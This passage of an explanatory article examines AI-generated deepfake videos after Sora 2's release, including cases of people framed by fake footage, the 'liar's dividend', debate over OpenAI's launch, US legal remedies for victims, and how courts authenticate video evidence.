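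In the closest real case, from Indonesia, TikTok users spread deepfakes that showed the businessman Jusuf Hamka and his daughter as criminals, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Target Indonesian Businessman and Daughter, Leading to Arrests* (2025), a short machine-written summary of news coverage. Police arrested one of the users, not the Hamkas. In Taiwan, fake videos made a student look indifferent after an accident that killed a policewoman, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Fuels Misinformation After Tainan Policewoman's Death* (2026). The student was a suspect, so the fakes made a real accusation worse.

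Other fakes show crimes without naming a culprit. The one most like the Target clip shows police arresting a woman in a niqab for theft in a supermarket while she tells them they can't arrest a Muslim. Full Fact's *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’* identified the clips as AI-generated from visual inconsistencies. The clips smear a whole group, and no individual could easily sue over them. In October 2026, *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Dupré, 2026) described TikTok users altering genuine arrest videos so that the officers seemed to grope the women they were arresting. Those fakes harm the women and falsely show real officers committing a sexual offence.

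Two cases from Florida are more worrying, because the authorities acted on the fakes. In March 2026 a man allegedly used an AI video to convince a sheriff's deputy that people were inside his patrol car. The deputy responded as if the threat were real, according to the AI Incident Database's *Florida Man Allegedly Used AI-Generated Deepfake Video to Falsely Report Break-In*. Investigators checked surveillance footage and found no break-in. FOX 13's *Deepfake video that triggered real deputy response leads to arrest* reported that police arrested the man in Puerto Rico. The hoax named no culprit, but it could have put anyone near the car at risk.

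In the other case, a woman named Melissa Sims says she spent two days in jail because her former boyfriend had used AI to fake messages from her. A headline in the AI Incident Database quotes her complaint that "no one verified the evidence". The messages were text, which people could fake long before AI. In Britain, a Derbyshire police officer is under criminal investigation for allegedly using AI to fabricate evidence, though not necessarily video. Beschizza (2026), in *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*, relayed a BBC report that this was thought to be the country's first such case.

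None of these cases ended with an AI video convicting an innocent person. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful frame-up would not appear in a database of known fakes. Incident reports suggest that deepfakes are used more often for fraud than for framing people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covered 108 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between November 2025 and January 2026, and put deepfake fraud at the top. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it can't be used to estimate how often either crime occurs.

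The main reason is probably that fraud makes money. The Sims case also suggests that a person who wants to hurt an acquaintance has easier ways to do it than making a convincing ten-second video. The danger is greatest in the first hours or days, when a police officer, an employer or a crowd may act before anyone has checked the footage.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

Another Bluesky user, also quoted by Tangermann, joked that the Target clip had given defence lawyers a "pre-written motion" against video evidence. In 2018, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had named the advantage liars gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend", and lawyers have already tried to use this argument.

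In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that they could not vouch for recorded remarks by Elon Musk because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath.

Politicians can try the same excuse outside court. In early September 2025, a few weeks before Sora 2 came out, a video showed someone throwing objects from a White House window. President Trump told reporters it was probably AI, although his press office had already said it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

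Such excuses may not persuade many people, at least when there is a video. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support among those who had read about the scandal, but had little effect among those who had watched it on video.

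The data predate tools like Sora 2, so the result may well have changed. Researchers should repeat the video experiment with people who have spent months seeing AI clips. Until then, the evidence that people can escape blame by calling real video fake consists mostly of anecdotes about people trying to do so.

### Less trust in all video

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen described the broadest fear, a world where people "can't really trust what they see", in an AP interview (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*). According to TechSpot's *Instagram CEO says in the age of AI, you can't assume what*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, similarly predicted that people would start with scepticism instead of assuming that what they see is real, and would pay more attention to who was sharing something and why.

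In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain different versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions misled relatively few viewers but left more of them uncertain, and the uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. The study used one video in one sitting, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

In Sora's first weeks, people more often believed fake clips than doubted real ones. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that users had shared as proof that police had detained and pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The clips drew millions of views, and many viewers thought they were real despite the Sora watermark.

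Journalists were also fooled by fake footage. During the US government shutdown that autumn, AI clips showed food-aid recipients threatening to ransack shops. According to CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks*, Fox News first reported on the clips as genuine and later corrected the story. Some of them briefly showed a Sora watermark, though it isn't certain which model made them all.

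More scepticism would have helped in those cases. The harm Branch described would occur if people also rejected good evidence. To measure whether they do, researchers need to test them on real videos as well as fakes.

### Should OpenAI have released Sora 2?

Solomon Messing, who studies social media and politics at New York University, gave the best reason for calm. "We were all collectively panicked about deepfakes a couple of years ago," he told NPR in a story carried by GBH, but few of those videos had gained traction and society had not "really decayed" because of them. But he also said that the quality of Sora's videos left him "sort of speechless" and that we might now be in an era when "seeing is not believing".

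OpenAI's leaders argued that an early release would help people adjust. Society and technology "have to co-evolve", Altman said in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He expected video models that could "deepfake anyone" to arrive very soon, whatever OpenAI did, and wanted to give people some exposure to them first. Bill Peebles agreed in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He thought people should start working out the rules while the technology was still at an intermediate stage, and he didn't want OpenAI to drop "bombshells on the world" after a research breakthrough.

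In Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter to Altman dated 10 November, Branch asked OpenAI to remove the model from its apps, its website and outside developers' software until it had worked with legal experts and civil rights groups on firm limits. He cited the NewsGuard test, the easily removed watermarks, and fetish videos that users had made of women with open cameos. He also warned about the 2026 midterm elections, but gave no example of anyone framed for a crime. In response, OpenAI pointed CyberScoop to its cameo rules and watermarks.

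The two sides disagree partly about whether withdrawing Sora would have changed much. When the Business & Human Rights Centre asked OpenAI about fake videos of immigration raids, the company replied that people make and share AI videos with many tools (*OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid*, 2025). Later events mostly support OpenAI's point. It closed the app more than six months before the midterms, yet political groups still bought millions of dollars' worth of AI-generated attack advertising, according to Punto Informatico's *Alexandr Wang di Meta pubblica un deepfake di Sam Altman*. The Taiwanese fakes and the altered arrest videos also came after the closure.

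A better test would compare reports of harmful fakes before and after April 2026, broken down by the tool that made them. Little change in the total would support Altman's claim that the problem was coming anyway, while a clear drop would support Public Citizen's position. The comparison would be messy because other companies' models improved during the same months.

The claim that exposure prepares people is easier to test. OpenAI could have given the app to randomly chosen people for a few weeks, then shown them and a control group a mix of real and fake clips. Co-evolution would have worked if the app's users spotted more fakes without rejecting more real videos. If they had called everything fake, OpenAI would have been producing the distrust that Branch feared.

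Altman and Peebles had a decent argument for letting the public see what such models could do. That argument is weaker for launching a social app within the same week, with likeness controls that OpenAI had to extend days later. Demonstrations and a smaller trial would also have shown people what the models could do. Branch's complaint to AP that OpenAI tends to "release something and apologize afterwards" seems fair on that point.

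### What could a victim do under US law?

Suppose somebody made a version of the Target clip showing an ordinary person without their consent, and sent it to that person's employer. The victim's most natural legal claim would be defamation. They would have to show that the video conveyed a false factual claim about them, that someone else saw it, and that the person who published it was at least careless about the truth. Many states treat a false accusation of a serious crime as so damaging that the victim doesn't have to prove a specific loss, although constitutional limits apply when the subject is of public concern.

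A public figure such as Altman would also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it. That would be easy to show against the person who made the fake. It would be harder to show that viewers would reasonably take the video as a claim of fact. Petersson's clip was plainly a joke, and US law protects parody that no reasonable person would believe. The same footage could be defamatory if someone cut the last line and captioned it "this man robbed our store".

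The victim would then need somebody to sue. Identifying the owner of an anonymous account may take months of subpoenas, and the owner may have no money or live abroad. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It also protects users who pass on someone else's post, but not from liability for accusations they add. Courts have not settled whether it would protect an AI company whose own model generated the video.

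The right of publicity, which comes from state law and varies widely, lets people object when others exploit their name or likeness. In many states the use must be commercial, such as an advertisement, so the right would do little for someone whose neighbour made a fake theft video out of spite and earned nothing from it. Some states also allow a privacy claim for putting a person in a "false light", but others reject it.

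The newest federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover a fake video of a clothed person shoplifting, or many of the fetish videos in Public Citizen's letter. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue, but only over intimate fakes.

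The NO FAKES Act would go further and give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their face and voice, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

Prosecutors can sometimes use older laws to punish the deception, but these charges don't remove a video from the internet. ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a former candidate with forgery in June 2026, alleging that he had posted AI-made endorsements and news articles. Florida authorities also accused the man in the patrol-car case of false reporting.

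### How do courts check a video?

Someone who offers a video as evidence in a US federal court must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. Most states have similar rules. A witness who saw the event can testify that the video shows it accurately. If nobody saw it, a person who knows the camera system can explain how it records and stores footage, and how this file came from it. A technician can also certify that a copy matches the original by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents.

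The Target clip would quickly fail as evidence of a theft, because Target would have no original recording, no guard who remembered the struggle and no camera covering that aisle from that angle. A video from a stranger's X account comes with no such supporting evidence, which is a good reason to doubt it however real it looks.

The threshold for authenticating video in court is fairly low, and a lying witness can vouch for a fake. In September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski threw out a California housing dispute after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a supposed witness. She noticed the odd voice and repeated facial expressions herself, but future fakes may not have those flaws.

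The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a rule under which a party who called a video a deepfake would have to produce some evidence for the claim. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely real than not. This is a sensible answer to the "pre-written motion", because a bare accusation would not force the other side to prove anything. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve, partly because courts had seen so few deepfakes.

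It published a different proposal, Rule 707, in August 2025, but that rule concerns the reliability of machine-generated analysis and would not cover forged footage. On the normal timetable, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and the deepfake rule at least a year later, so courts in late 2026 are still using the old rules.

Those rules offer little protection outside the trial. Police can arrest someone, and a judge can set bail, on material that nobody has authenticated. The rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing either. In October 2026 an appeals court found that an AI video of a manslaughter victim had improperly influenced the judge at sentencing, and ordered a new sentencing hearing for the convicted man, according to gen-ai.news' *Court Orders Man to Be Resentenced After Judge Was Affected by AI* (2026). The ruling didn't involve a dispute over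 whether the video was real.

### Meta's video of Altman

In early November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an AI-generated video of Altman on Instagram to promote Muse, Meta's AI agent for consumers. It shows Wang, Mark Zuckerberg and Jolly, the Muse mascot, on a video call with Altman, who is dressed as Jolly in a furry hooded suit and face paint. The caption describes the call as a meeting of "the homies" about OpenAI's product strategy.

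The Verge's reporting, as relayed by Punto Informatico, does not show that Altman agreed to this. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the post had an AI label and pointed out that Altman had made his face available for AI videos when OpenAI launched Sora. OpenAI did not respond to The Verge's questions. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026) suggests that the clip lacked clear disclosure, but the more detailed Italian account says it was labelled, as Meta requires for AI videos of people.

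Clayton's argument extends Altman's old consent well beyond its original setting. Altman had opened his cameo to users of one app, where he could see every video, delete any of them and withdraw his permission. That app had been closed for six months. There is no sign that he had any of those powers over Wang's clip, and he would have had to ask a competitor to take it down.

Nobody is likely to believe that Altman attended a meeting dressed as a cartoon mascot, so a defamation claim would probably fail. A right of publicity claim fits better because Wang used Altman's face to promote a product, although Meta could defend the clip as satire of a rival. Altman would have a stronger publicity claim over that clip than an ordinary person would have over a fake theft video that made nobody any money.
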